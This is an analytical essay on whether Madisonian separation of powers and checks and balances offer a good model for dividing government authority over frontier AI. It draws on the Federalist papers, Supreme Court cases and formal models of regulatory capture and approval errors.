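# Separation of powers as a model for dividing control over frontier AI

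## What separation of powers is and what there is to divide in frontier AI

Separation of powers is a constitutional design that divides government among three separate branches. A legislature makes the law, an executive carries it out, and courts judge disputes under it. Constitutions can also include checks and balances, which are powers that let one branch block, review or undo what another does, such as a president's veto over a bill. The United States Constitution combines the two, and James Madison, one of its main drafters, wrote the best-known defence of combining them.

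A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that is about as capable as the best existing ones, or more capable. A government that wants some control over such models must assign three jobs: deciding which models are dangerous, testing them, and telling companies whether they may release them. These jobs became a practical matter in 2026, when the US government began in effect to approve releases without a licensing statute (a law that forbids an activity until a public body permits it). Whether Madison's separation of powers is a good guide to dividing these jobs depends on what it requires, which is less separation than its name suggests and many more institutional mechanisms.

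### Madison's argument

Early in 1788, while New Yorkers were debating whether to ratify the Constitution, Madison defended it in *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay. He was answering opponents who complained that the Constitution blended the three branches, when a free government ought to keep them apart.

In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison accepted the principle behind the complaint. He wrote that gathering legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands "may justly be pronounced the very definition of tyranny", whether one person or many held it and whether or not they were elected. But he disputed how much separation the principle requires.

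Madison's opponents relied on Montesquieu, the French writer whose *Spirit of the Laws* (1748) was the founders' main source for the theory, according to the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances*. But Montesquieu's model of political liberty was Britain, where the king could veto bills and appointed the judges, and one house of the legislature was the highest court of appeal. He therefore cannot have meant that no branch may have a part in another's work. Madison took him to mean only that liberty ends when whoever holds the *whole* power of one branch also holds the *whole* power of another. That is because a ruler who both writes and enforces the laws can write oppressive ones with their enforcement in mind, and a judge who also makes the law can decide cases however he likes.

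Madison then went through eleven state constitutions and found that none kept the branches wholly apart, including those that promised to. Maryland's declared that the three powers should be forever separate, but let the legislature choose the governor. This is evidence that partial mixing was normal, but poor evidence that it was safe. Madison partly admitted this when he wrote that the state constitutions showed signs of haste and inexperience, and that some had mixed the powers too far.

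In the next essay, *The Federalist 48* (1788), Madison made the stronger claim that some mixing is necessary, because separation will not last unless each branch has some control over the others. He argued that written boundaries, which he called "parchment barriers", do not hold by themselves, and he took his evidence from two states. Virginia's constitution separated the branches on paper but left judges and executive officers dependent on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, reported that the legislature decided disputes that belonged to the courts and was getting into the habit of directing the executive. "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one", he wrote of its members. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the state's record in 1783 and 1784 and found that the legislature had passed laws without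 first printing the bills for the public, violated the right to trial by jury, and changed judicial salaries that the constitution required to be fixed.

Both states had the written rule and broke it. That is enough to argue against relying on a written rule alone, even though two hand-picked states are not a representative sample.

In both examples the legislature oversteps its powers, and Madison meant this as a general warning about republics. He thought an elected assembly was the most dangerous branch because its powers are broad and hard to define and it controls the pay of officials in the other branches. He excused many of the Pennsylvania executive's breaches as products of the war. His design therefore guards mainly against the legislature, which matters when applying it to frontier AI, where the American executive has acted first and Congress has yet to pass a licensing law.

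Madison's remedy comes in *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay Hamilton also claimed, though the internal evidence favours Madison. The members of each branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others, and as little control as possible over their pay. The officials in each branch also need the constitutional means to resist the others, such as the veto, and a personal motive for doing so, such as a president's wish to keep the powers of the office. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", Madison wrote. The arrangement is designed not to rely on good character: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." Elections remain the main control on government, with the rivalry of the branches as a backup. Formal models of divided authority have since shown that such rivalry restrains power only under certain conditions.

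Madison came closest to addressing the problem of expertise, which arises in any technical field, when he relaxed the rule on appointments for judges. He accepted that another branch could choose them because their work requires unusual qualifications, and the best method is whichever one finds qualified people. He also argued that permanent tenure would soon free judges from any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. Modern removal protection laws extend this idea of job security to the heads of some agencies, who can be dismissed only for stated causes.

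Madison also counted the division between the states and the national government as a second layer of security, since each would control the other. *Constitutional Intelligence*, a 2023 opinion piece in The American Conservative, was an early attempt to apply these ideas to AI. It reworked Madison's line about angels and concluded that the Senate should vote on international AI agreements as treaties and that the states should be free to make their own AI policy. Neither conclusion helps much with the harder problem of how to divide the work inside a national regulator.

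### Separation is one thing and checking is another

The phrase "separation of powers" often covers both the separation of functions and checks and balances. Waldron, in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, complains that writers conflate the case for separating functions, the case for checks and balances, and the case for spreading power in general. Carolan, another legal scholar, distinguishes the first two by whether they focus on which power is being exercised or on who is exercising it. In an account based on checks, which power someone exercises matters less, as long as the system restrains them.

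Separation and checks can conflict. Kavanagh points out that separation favours independence, while checks require one branch to interfere in another's work, and scholars have long disagreed about whether checks belong to the theory or depart from it. The president's veto, for example, is a check that breaches strict separation by giving the executive a part in lawmaking. Functions can also be separated without checks, as they would be if one agency wrote the safety rules for AI models, another enforced them, and neither could stop or correct the other.

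Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, breaks the idea down further. There is no single separation of powers, argues Sunstein, in *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It* (2025). There are six prohibitions, two for each branch:

| Branch | First prohibition | Second prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | It may not execute the law | It may not judge cases |
| Executive | It may not make law | It may not judge cases |
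| Courts | They may not make law | They may not execute the law |

The Constitution does not explicitly state any of the six prohibitions. They are inferred from how it assigns legislative power to Congress, executive power to the president and judicial power to the courts. In Sunstein's view, the prohibitions by themselves have nothing to do with checks and balances, and each rests on a guess about how institutions are likely to behave. He sees the ban on legislatures executing the law as a safeguard of liberty. Congress can make something a crime, but a different body decides whether to prosecute, so the citizen has two layers of protection. But if the executive is lazy or controlled by a well-organised private group, the guess is wrong, and the second layer only prevents a good law from being enforced.

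The prohibition against the executive making law matters most for AI, and Sunstein calls it a strong candidate for first among equals. The executive generally needs what he calls a "permission slip" from Congress to act against citizens. The Supreme Court took this position in *Youngstown* (1952), when it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills. The legislature may delegate a great deal of discretion to the executive, but Sunstein insists that executive authority must be "granted, not asserted".

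Sunstein himself raises the obvious objection that a ban on executive lawmaking may leave a catastrophe unaddressed if gridlock or the problem's complexity prevents the legislature from dealing with it. People who fear that AI capabilities will outrun Congress are in effect making the same objection. Sunstein would still not allow a general domestic emergency power. He offers no proof for the six prohibitions and says none is available, but he calls them "a terrific bet" in most times and places.

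The six are not enough on their own. According to Liberty Fund's *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, a chapter by the political theorist M. J. C. Vile, separation alone has uniformly failed as a basis for stable government, so later constitutional theories combined it with checks and balances. Madison had reached much the same view from the experience of Virginia and Pennsylvania.

### What courts can do

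Judicial review is a court's power to set aside a law or an official act as unlawful or unconstitutional. Hamilton made the classic argument for it in *The Federalist 78* (1788), treating the legislature as an agent of the people. The people give the legislature limited authority through the Constitution, and any act beyond that authority is void. Hamilton argued that legislators are badly placed to judge the limits of their own powers, so the task falls to the courts, whose ordinary work is interpreting law. This does not make judges superior to legislators, because both answer to the people, whose will the Constitution records.

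Hamilton thought this safe because courts are weak. They command neither the army nor the budget, have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and depend on the executive even to carry out their rulings. He insisted that judges keep their posts during good behaviour because a weak branch needs protection. He also argued that permanent tenure would attract skilled judges, since few people ever master a free country's vast body of laws and precedents, and fewer still would give up a lucrative legal practice for a temporary seat. He meant legal skill, and the essay offers no guidance on how a judge should weigh a technical dispute about what a machine can do.

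The Supreme Court first used the power against an act of Congress in 1803, as the Federal Judicial Center's *Marbury v. Madison (1803)* records. In 1801 the outgoing president, John Adams, had signed William Marbury's commission as a justice of the peace. The new secretary of state, James Madison, refused to hand it over. Marbury asked the Supreme Court for a mandamus, an order that compels an official to perform a duty.

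Chief Justice John Marshall decided the case in three steps. First, Marbury had a right to the commission, because the appointment was complete once the president had signed it and the secretary had affixed the seal. Second, he was legally entitled to a remedy. Third, the Supreme Court could not provide it. Congress had authorised the Court to issue such orders, but the Constitution let it hear most kinds of case only on appeal, and Marbury had brought his case directly to the Court. The statute therefore conflicted with the Constitution and was void. Marbury lost, but the ruling gave the courts a recognised power to strike down laws.

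Sources disagree about how new this was. The National Archives' *Marbury v. Madison (1803)* credits Marshall with establishing judicial review and completing the system of checks. Teaching American History's *Marbury v. Madison* holds that Marshall was restating Hamilton and never claimed the courts were the only interpreters of the Constitution. The second reading fits the dates and the text better. Hamilton's essay is fifteen years older than the decision, and Marshall wrote that it is the province and duty of the courts to say what the law is, but not that only they may do so.

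In *Marbury v. Madison*, Marshall also distinguished two kinds of official act, and this less famous part of the opinion matters more for AI. Where the Constitution or a statute leaves a matter to the executive's discretion, the decision is political, and courts may not inquire into how the official made it. Where the law assigns an official a specific duty, and a person's rights depend on its performance, the injured person can sue. An AI company's ability to challenge an official's decision therefore depends largely on what the legislature has written. If a statute requires an official to permit any model that passes a stated test, a company whose model has passed can go to court with a definite claim. If no statute sets a duty or a standard, the company's claim is much weaker under Marshall's distinction.

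The case also depended on whether the president could dismiss Marbury. Marbury's right was secure because the law gave him five years in office. Marshall noted that if the president had been free to remove him at will, the commission could have been stopped at any time.

### The agency that does all three

Madison wrote about a Congress, a president and judges. Much of modern federal regulation comes from agencies, and a single agency may write rules, investigate breaches and decide individual cases.

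The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is the standard example. *General Rulemaking Grants and the Federal Trade Commission* (Katz, George and colleagues, 2025) describes how Congress has for decades given agencies open-ended authority to write rules that carry out its statutes. Litigants are now challenging these grants, and the Commission's is their main target. Agencies also decide individual cases. The Heritage Foundation's *A Note on Administrative Agencies* sorts these into enforcement cases such as the Commission's, benefits cases such as those of the Social Security Administration, and decisions on licences and permits by bodies like the Environmental Protection Agency. Many of these cases are handled informally, and the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies must act, sets almost no procedural requirements for those. Other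 sources, such as the agency's own statute or the constitutional right to due process, may set some.

Licensing appears in that list as a kind of judging. An official who decides whether a company may release a model works for the executive but, like a judge, applies a standard to a single party based on the evidence.

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect the heads of regulatory agencies from dismissal by the president. An executive body whose heads have this protection is called an independent agency. In *Debunking Humphrey's Executor*, Crane (2015) writes that the justices pictured the Federal Trade Commission as apolitical, uniquely expert, and engaged in "quasi-legislative and quasi-judicial" work, but doubts that this picture justified the result.

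Sunstein is blunter about the overlap. He writes that of course the executive judges cases, and that it does so every day. He finds this acceptable as long as real courts can hold the agency to the law and check that its findings of fact have a sufficient basis. Likewise, an agency may issue binding rules if, and only if, Congress has authorised it to. On this account, an agency can thoroughly mix the powers as long as Congress authorises its work at the start and the courts review it at the end.

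Madison's test was whether the whole of one power had joined the whole of another, and an agency that holds part of each power under a statute passes it. Other critics, Kavanagh reports, therefore seem too quick to conclude that the three-branch scheme is out of date because it has no place for this "fourth branch". But power can still be concentrated on a smaller scale if Congress never granted the agency its powers or no court can hear a complaint against it. The agency is then lawmaker, prosecutor and judge within its own field, and a company in that field has no other body to appeal to.

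### What a frontier AI regime contains

*Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), is the most useful early inventory of the powers involved. Its contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies that the rules would bind (OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft). The paper proposes a process for setting safety standards and ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, including mandatory disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. To secure compliance, it considers voluntary certification, an authority with power to punish and, for the highest-risk activities, a licence to deploy a model widely or perhaps even to develop one.

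These proposals, plus a right of appeal, can be grouped into six functions. The third column below is a first guess at where each would fit in Madison's scheme.

| Function | What somebody has to decide | Provisional home |
|---|---|---|
| Setting thresholds | Which models the rules cover, and how much capability is too dangerous | Legislature for the outline, executive for the detail |
| Testing | What a given model can do | Executive |
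| Permitting release | Whether this model meets the standard | Executive, though the work resembles judging |
| Ordering a withdrawal | Whether a released model must come off the market | Executive |
| Punishing | Whether a developer broke the rules, and the penalty | Executive to bring the case, courts to decide or review it |
| Hearing appeals | Whether an official acted within the law | Courts |

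The executive has a role in five of the six functions. Sorting functions by branch, as separation alone requires, would therefore leave most of the regime with the executive. Any restraint on the executive would have to come from checks.

Some rows fit badly. Setting thresholds looks like lawmaking, but a legislature can hardly amend a statute every time the technology changes. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that an expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and revise it. They worry about "regulatory creep", in which the regulator expands the list over time, and note that a legislature could guard against this by naming the factors the regulator must consider. This is ordinary limited delegation, and how well it works depends on how tightly the legislature drafts the limits.

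Testing is the oddest of the six, because Madison's scheme has no branch for finding facts, yet every later decision depends on it. If the law forbids releasing models above a certain level of capability, whoever measures a model's capability comes close to deciding whether it can be released. That measurement was not routine when the white paper appeared. The paper described evaluation methods as being at an early stage and said future ones should rely less on the evaluator's own judgement. Government testing before release is called pre-release review, whether or not the government can stop the release. The two versions may differ less in practice than they do on paper.

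Withdrawing a model raises a problem of timing that the eighteenth-century texts do not address. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But once the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are on the open internet, no order can get them back. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model on application, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. If an official wrongly blocks a release, a court can reverse the decision after some delay, but if the official wrongly allows one and the weights get out, an appeal comes too late. This is an argument for putting checks before the decision as well as after it, though checks before the decision slow a regulator down.

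Madison's scheme also leaves out the developers, who know more about their models than any official does. He wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and must then be obliged to control itself. Most early writing on AI regulation was about controlling the governed, but Anderljung and colleagues also raised the second problem. They warned that a power to hold back frontier models could serve narrow political interests or a corrupt or authoritarian regime. They asked where the authority should sit, which institutional checks and balances should surround it, and what minimum of power a regulator needs to be effective. They said the issue was complex and needed thorough treatment, but did not pursue it further.

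## When dividing authority restrains it and when it fails

Madison expected rival branches to restrain each other, but he had no way of working out when they would. Since the 1990s, economists have studied the problem with formal models in which voters, officials and companies pursue their own interests under stated rules. The main models deal with taxes, bribery and regulated firms rather than AI, and the mechanisms they describe carry over to AI only where their assumptions hold.

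### Agreement and opposed interests

Persson, Roland and Tabellini give the best-known formal version of Madison's argument in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). They treat a constitution as an incomplete contract. Because it cannot cover every situation, officials have room to abuse their power, and elections only partly discourage them. Separating the executive from the legislature helps voters if the two bodies have conflicting interests and policy requires the agreement of both.

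Without those conditions, separation can do harm. *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), an earlier version of the work, warns that a badly designed division creates a "common pool" problem, in which several people draw on one resource and none bears the full cost.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one official controls a budget of 100 each term. She can take all of it and lose the next election, or take less every term and stay in office. If she values each term at 80% of the one before, taking 20 a term indefinitely is worth 100 to her (20 + 16 + 12.8 and so on), the same as taking the whole budget once. Voters must therefore let her take 20 a term to keep her from taking everything.

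If a second official gains access to the same budget and neither needs the other's consent, each could take whatever the other leaves. Voters must therefore let both take enough to make restraint worthwhile, about 16.7 each. The loss rises from a fifth of the budget to a third, although no single official has more power than before.

If one official sets the total that the two may take and the other decides who gets it, the loss can fall well below 20, in principle to zero. The first has no reason to raise the total, because the second would keep the extra, and the second has no power to raise it. But if the two privately agree to share the proceeds, they are in effect one official again, and the loss returns to 20. Persson and colleagues saw this danger in parliamentary systems and concluded that the rules for appointing a government there must guard against collusion.

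For frontier AI, it is easy to write a rule that requires two agencies to agree before a model is released. If the agencies could instead make separate demands on the same developers, both would draw on the same pool of the developers' time and goodwill. It is much harder to give the agencies opposed interests. A trade office that wants American companies to sell their models abroad and a security agency that will be blamed for a cyberattack want somewhat different things, but both may answer to the same president.

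### When one party holds both branches

"Separation of Parties, Not Powers", a 2006 article by the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, argues that Congress and the president often lack opposing interests. Madison had assumed that members of Congress would defend Congress because their own power depended on it. Levinson and Pildes answered that a legislator's prospects depend far more on party. An investigation that embarrasses the president hurts the legislators who start it if the president belongs to their party, and helps them if the president belongs to the other party. On this view, the rivalry that Madison relied on exists when different parties control the branches and mostly disappears when one party controls both.

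The historical record gives this some support. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* (January 2018) lists the occasions when Congress seriously checked the executive: Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying, and the Iran-Contra hearings. Each time, Democrats controlled Congress and the president was a Republican. The House had by then impeached two presidents, Andrew Johnson and Bill Clinton, both Democrats facing a Republican Congress, although Johnson is an awkward case because he had reached office as Abraham Lincoln's running mate. The House has since impeached Donald Trump twice, both times under a Democratic majority.

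A list of successes can show that divided government helps, but it omits the years when different parties held the branches and Congress still did little. The legal scholar Elinson examines those years and finds that opposing majorities have yet to mount a sustained defence of Congress's powers. Elinson attributes this to disagreements within parties. For example, disagreements among House Democrats delayed the first Trump impeachment inquiry for months and narrowed the charges. Divided government therefore seems nearly necessary for a serious check by Congress, but far from sufficient.

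A problem with relying on congressional oversight to restrain the officials who approve AI models is that election results could strengthen or weaken this check even if the law stayed the same. A body with members from both parties, or a court whose judges cannot be voted out, would depend less on who won.

### Splitting what regulators know

Dividing authority also works, in a different way, against capture, in which a regulator serves a company instead of the public. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of regulators against collusive behavior*, assumed that regulators are self-interested and that the firm knows things about itself that the public does not. They showed that separating regulators can then act as a commitment against capture, because splitting the tasks and the means of monitoring the firm can leave each regulator with less freedom to make wasteful private deals.

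In a simplified example, again with invented numbers, a firm has two damaging facts to hide. Hiding both is worth $10 million to it, but hiding one is worth only $3 million if the other comes out. A single regulator who discovers both facts can demand up to $10 million for silence, so the public would have to offer about that much to make honest reporting the better choice. Now suppose two regulators discover one fact each, and neither knows what the other has found or will report. If each wants a price the firm is certain to accept, neither can ask for more than $3 million, so the public can secure honest reporting by offering them $3 million each, or $6 million in total.

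Laffont and Martimort found that their result holds under changes in the firm's preferences and in the order of events, as long as regulators make only "safe" offers, which the firm accepts whatever its characteristics. Regulators who risk refusal by asking for a higher price could weaken the protection. Two regulators who share information and bargain together could also weaken it, because they would then know as much as the single regulator did.

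The AI equivalent would be one office that tests whether a model can carry out cyberattacks and another that inspects how well the developer protects the model's weights. A developer seeking improper leniency would need to influence both. If the second office only reads the first office's report, it adds no information, and the developer needs to influence only the first.

Dividing authority also has drawbacks, however. In *Coordination and the Provision of Incentives to a Common Regulated Firm*, Caro Burnett and Carrasco (2011) modelled two regulators who oversee one firm without fully coordinating. In their model, these regulators monitor the firm more and set it easier cost targets than coordinated regulators do. A frontier developer overseen by two uncoordinated offices might likewise face more inspections and a weaker standard, although a cost target is only loosely analogous to a safety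 standard.

### Officials who become cheaper to buy

Laffont and Martimort's result suggests that dividing authority protects against private money. Acemoglu, Robinson and Torvik (2013), in *Why Do Voters Dismantle Checks and Balances?*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. Their model has a poor majority and a small rich elite. Voters first decide by referendum whether the constitution should include checks, and then elect a president and a legislator. Politicians want money for themselves, but they also care about their own income group. With probability *q*, the elite organises well enough to bribe or lobby politicians.

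Without checks, a president from the poor majority taxes at the highest possible rate, keeps part of the revenue and gives the rest to the poor. This is already the president's ideal outcome, so the elite cannot gain from any bribe the president would accept.

With checks, the legislator can redirect any money that the president tries to keep, so the president keeps nothing and the poor receive all of the revenue. This is the benefit Madison promised. But a president who gets nothing from office places a high value on the first dollar of a bribe, so an organised elite needs only a small bribe to get the poor's share reduced.

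Poor voters thus weigh a certain loss against a possible one. Let *R* be the amount an unchecked president would keep and *T* the total tax revenue. If politicians care mostly about money, a president whom the elite has bought gives the poor nothing, and voters prefer to drop the checks when

*q* > *R* / *T*.

For instance, if an unchecked president would keep 20% of revenue, voters drop the checks once the elite's chance of being able to bribe exceeds 20%.

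Courts can change that choice. If an honest court prevents bribery with probability *s*, the chance of a successful bribe falls from *q* to (1 − *s*)*q*. If *q* is 30% and the court stops half of all attempts, the chance falls to 15%, and the same voters now keep the checks. A court that the elite can also bribe helps much less, and where officials care mostly about money, it doesn't change the condition under which voters keep the checks.

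Acemoglu and colleagues support the model with three Latin American referendums that strengthened presidents. New constitutions won 72% of the vote in Venezuela in 1999, 64% in Ecuador in 2008 and 61% in Bolivia in 2009. In each country, the president's supporters complained that a wealthy oligarchy controlled politicians. This evidence fits the model, but it also fits simpler explanations based on the presidents' popularity. Acemoglu and colleagues concede that the presidents' speeches do not explicitly include the idea that checks and balances make politicians "cheaper to buy". They also limit their claim to countries with weak institutions.

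The United States is not an obvious example of such a country, but the mechanism requires only a large gap in resources and officials who gain little from their posts. Frontier developers have far more money than the people who review their models, and they can legally entice officials with well-paid jobs after government. Rules that narrow an official's discretion leave fewer chances to exploit the office, but they may also make those jobs more tempting. The case of the honest court suggests pairing such rules with an independent body that can detect improper influence.

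### Two approvers who make honest mistakes

Bribery and party loyalty are not the only reasons why a second check can fail. Suppose that two honest bodies must both approve a model before its release, and that each wrongly approves a dangerous model with probability *p* = 0.10. How often a dangerous model gets past both depends on how far their mistakes coincide. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, so that *r* = 0 means the errors are unrelated and *r* = 1 means the two bodies always make the same ones. The probability that both wrongly approve is

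*p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*).

Suppose also that each body wrongly refuses a safe model with probability 0.10, and that these errors have the same correlation between the two bodies. A safe model is blocked if either body wrongly refuses it. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured such error rates for frontier models.

| Correlation of errors | Dangerous model wrongly approved | Safe model wrongly refused |
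|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | 1% | 19% |
| *r* = 0.8 | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| *r* = 1 | 10% | 10% |

A single body would score 10% in both columns. Adding an independent second body cuts wrong approvals by nine percentage points, but adding one whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.8 cuts them by only 1.8. A second check therefore adds little if it relies on the first one's information. It may even do harm by reassuring people. An official who assumed that the two bodies were independent would put the risk at 1% when it was 8.2%. Correlation is likely to be high if both bodies depend on evidence from the developer.

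The last column shows how a second check increases refusals of safe models. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a single body approves 5 of the dangerous ones and refuses 95 of the safe ones. Adding an independent body lowers the expected number of dangerous approvals to 0.5 but raises the number of safe models refused to about 180. It therefore refuses 19 more safe models for every additional dangerous one it stops. The ratio is the same at *r* = 0.8, because correlation reduces both kinds of additional refusal by the same proportion.

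Whether 19 to 1 is an acceptable ratio depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The case for requiring two approvals is strongest for models whose weights will be published, because published weights can't be recalled, and weaker for models that stay on the developer's own computers. Letting either body approve a model alone is the worst arrangement for safety. If the two bodies' errors were independent, 19% of dangerous models would get through. Developers would also soon learn which body was easier to satisfy.

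Political scientists have long argued over the same trade-off in legislatures with two chambers. *Optimal Checks and Balances Under Policy Uncertainty* (Gratton and Morelli, 2021) quotes a complaint from 1935 that for every poor measure a second chamber defeats, two or more good ones probably fail. In the paper's own model, a proposer and a veto player both want voters to think them competent. Incompetent proposers put forward bad reforms because proposing nothing would reveal their incompetence. Incompetent veto players cannot tell good reforms from bad ones, and may block reforms to look competent when voters are likely to see the results soon.

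The value of a veto depends on how quickly voters can judge the outcome. Gratton and Morelli find that a second veto always helps when nearly all politicians are competent or nearly all are incompetent. When the mix is more even, it helps only if voters have trouble holding politicians to account. Decisions that are hard for voters to evaluate and slow to take effect need more checks than routine ones.

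Most decisions about frontier AI fit that description, which is an argument for a second approver. But in the model, voters learn whether a reform was good only if it goes ahead. The same would be true of many AI releases. A dangerous system may cause visible damage once released, but few people would ever find out that a refused system had been safe. Officials who care about their reputations would lean towards refusal, so there could be more wrong refusals than the table shows.

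Checks that block too much can also lose public support. Forteza, Mussio and Pereyra (2023) ran a laboratory experiment in which people chose between a decision rule with checks and balances and one without. As predicted, participants were more likely to weaken the checks when the legislature was blocking a reform, but they did so whether the reform was harmful or beneficial. Laboratory choices are a rough guide to politics, but the finding suggests that a review body that often holds up popular models could lose support even when it is right to block them.

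## The legislature: writing the rules and granting the power

Congress cannot vote on every new AI model, but it can set in advance, by statute, how much power officials have over them. Under Marshall's distinction in *Marbury*, the statute's wording also affects the strength of a developer's case in court.

A statute that lets an agency license frontier models has to specify which models and developers need a licence and what the agency must find before it refuses one. It also needs a procedure, remedies for both sides, and an expiry date for each order and perhaps for the power itself. The executive will fill in whatever Congress leaves open, such as what happens when the agency misses a deadline for a decision. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through, but if it counts as refusal, an official can block a model indefinitely without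 giving a reason that a court could examine.

### How much Congress can hand over

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and the Supreme Court reads this as forbidding Congress to give that power away. But Congress may give an agency broad discretion if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. This test is easy to pass. According to the Harvard Law Review's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court has struck down only two statutes for delegating too much, both in 1935.

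The U.S. Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission sets the charges that telecommunications companies pay into it. According to the Congressional Research Service's report on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the challengers complained that the statute put no objective limit on the amount raised and let the Commission add new principles at will. The Court rejected the challenge by six votes to three. Under its decision, Congress must make clear "the general policy" and "the boundaries" of the agency's authority. The majority found a boundary in the statute's word "sufficient", which allowed the Commission to raise enough to support the services and no more.

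A law telling an agency to refuse a licence when a model's catastrophic risks outweigh its benefits would very probably pass this test. In 1943 the Court upheld a broadcast licensing system whose standard was little more than the public interest. But Justice Kagan wrote for the majority in the 2025 case that Congress must give more guidance when a power affects the whole economy than when it concerns a narrow technical matter, and the three dissenters wanted a stricter rule. A careful drafter would therefore give the agency more guidance than the test seems to require.

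The case also bears on private auditors, who appear in several AI proposals. A private company runs the fund's finances, and the Court accepted this because the Commission makes the final decisions. Congress could probably have private experts assess frontier models if a government agency likewise made the final decisions.

### Large decisions and old statutes

The major questions doctrine is a tighter limit. Congress can still let an agency make decisions of vast economic or political significance, but it must say so clearly. The doctrine therefore matters most when officials claim a new power under an old law.

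The leading case on the major questions doctrine is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Environmental Protection Agency had read a Clean Air Act section on the "best system of emission reduction" as letting it push electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. The Court ruled 6–3 against the agency. Chief Justice Roberts stressed that the agency had found a sweeping power in a rarely used provision, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to create such a programme itself. CBS News notes that the Court's conservative justices also relied on the doctrine to strike down President Biden's student loan forgiveness and block a pandemic ban on evictions.

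In February 2026 the doctrine came up in a case against a Republican president. President Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate … importation" in an emergency. He named drug trafficking and trade deficits as the emergencies, but in practice used the tariffs to put pressure on other countries, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court held that the phrase does not authorise tariffs, a conclusion that the Congressional Research Service (2026) traces to the meaning of "regulate" and the rest of the statute. The justices divided as follows in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*:

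| Part of the ruling | Content | Justices |
|---|---|---|
| Parts I, II-A-1 and II-B | The statute does not authorise tariffs | Roberts, Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson |
| Parts II-A-2 and III | The major questions doctrine also rules them out | Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett |
| Dissents | The statute does authorise them | Thomas, Alito, Kavanaugh |

Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes and still applies when a case involves foreign affairs, as Reason (2026) reports. Those statements would help an AI developer a great deal, but that part of his opinion got only three votes, so it does not bind lower courts. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. Kavanaugh had noted in the 2025 case that the Court had never applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy. The Volokh Conspiracy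 (2026), a legal blog, counts four opinions in the tariff case that accept the doctrine, each in a different way.

A developer challenging a licensing requirement that officials had read into an older law would therefore do best to argue from the words of that law, as the winning side did in the tariff litigation. If the words are ambiguous, the outcome may depend largely on whether the government can present its decision as a matter of national security. It could easily make that argument for the export order of June 2026.

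### What the president can do with and without a statute

A president may also claim the power to act without a statute. The usual guide to such claims is Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, the steel mills case. The opinion sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done about them.

If Congress has authorised the act, the president's power is at its greatest, because it combines his own authority with whatever Congress can give him. If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the act falls in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome depends more on events than on legal theory. If Congress has explicitly or implicitly ruled out the act, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb" and he must rely on constitutional powers that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last group. Congress had passed other procedures for such emergencies,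 and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a seizure power for labour disputes.

Without a licensing statute, a president who tells developers to wait for approval is in the zone of twilight at best. He can claim stronger authority by citing an export or emergency law, but the dispute is then about what that law authorises, and the tariff ruling becomes relevant. By passing a licensing statute, Congress would strengthen his authority over developers within the statute's terms and weaken it outside them.

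### Taking the power back

The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot keep a veto for itself over the use of a power it has granted, though that would be the most obvious way to control it. A statute could not, for example, let the agency license models but allow the Senate to cancel any licence within 60 days.

Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives then overturned the suspension by its own vote, as the immigration statute allowed. The Supreme Court held that when Congress changes the legal rights of people outside Congress, it must do so by legislation, which both houses pass and the president can sign or veto. A Senate vote to cancel a licence would change a developer's rights in the same way. Even a vote by both houses would be invalid unless the measure also went to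 the president. Justice Powell objected for a different reason, that the House had in effect judged one person's case. His objection fits licensing well because licensing is also a kind of judging.

Justice White's dissent warned that Congress would now have to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and handing its power to others. Congress still has some ways around that choice, but each has limits:

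- **Hearings.** Committees can demand documents and testimony. They can embarrass an official, but they can't reverse a decision.
- **Appropriations.** An agency cannot spend money that Congress has not provided. This is a strong threat but a blunt one, because cutting a testing budget may leave the power to block models in place while removing the evidence for using it well.
- **Disapproval by new law.** The Congressional Review Act of 1996 provides a fast procedure for overturning agency rules, which the Senate minority cannot block with a filibuster. The president can still veto the result, and the procedure leaves out rules aimed at particular parties, so it probably would not reach a decision about one company's model.

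Expiry dates help more than any of these. If the president misuses a permanent power, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override his veto and take it back. If the power expires after three years, he needs majorities in both houses to keep it. *Chadha* does not forbid expiry dates. But a deadlocked Congress could let a useful safety power lapse by accident.

### Congress after the November 2026 elections

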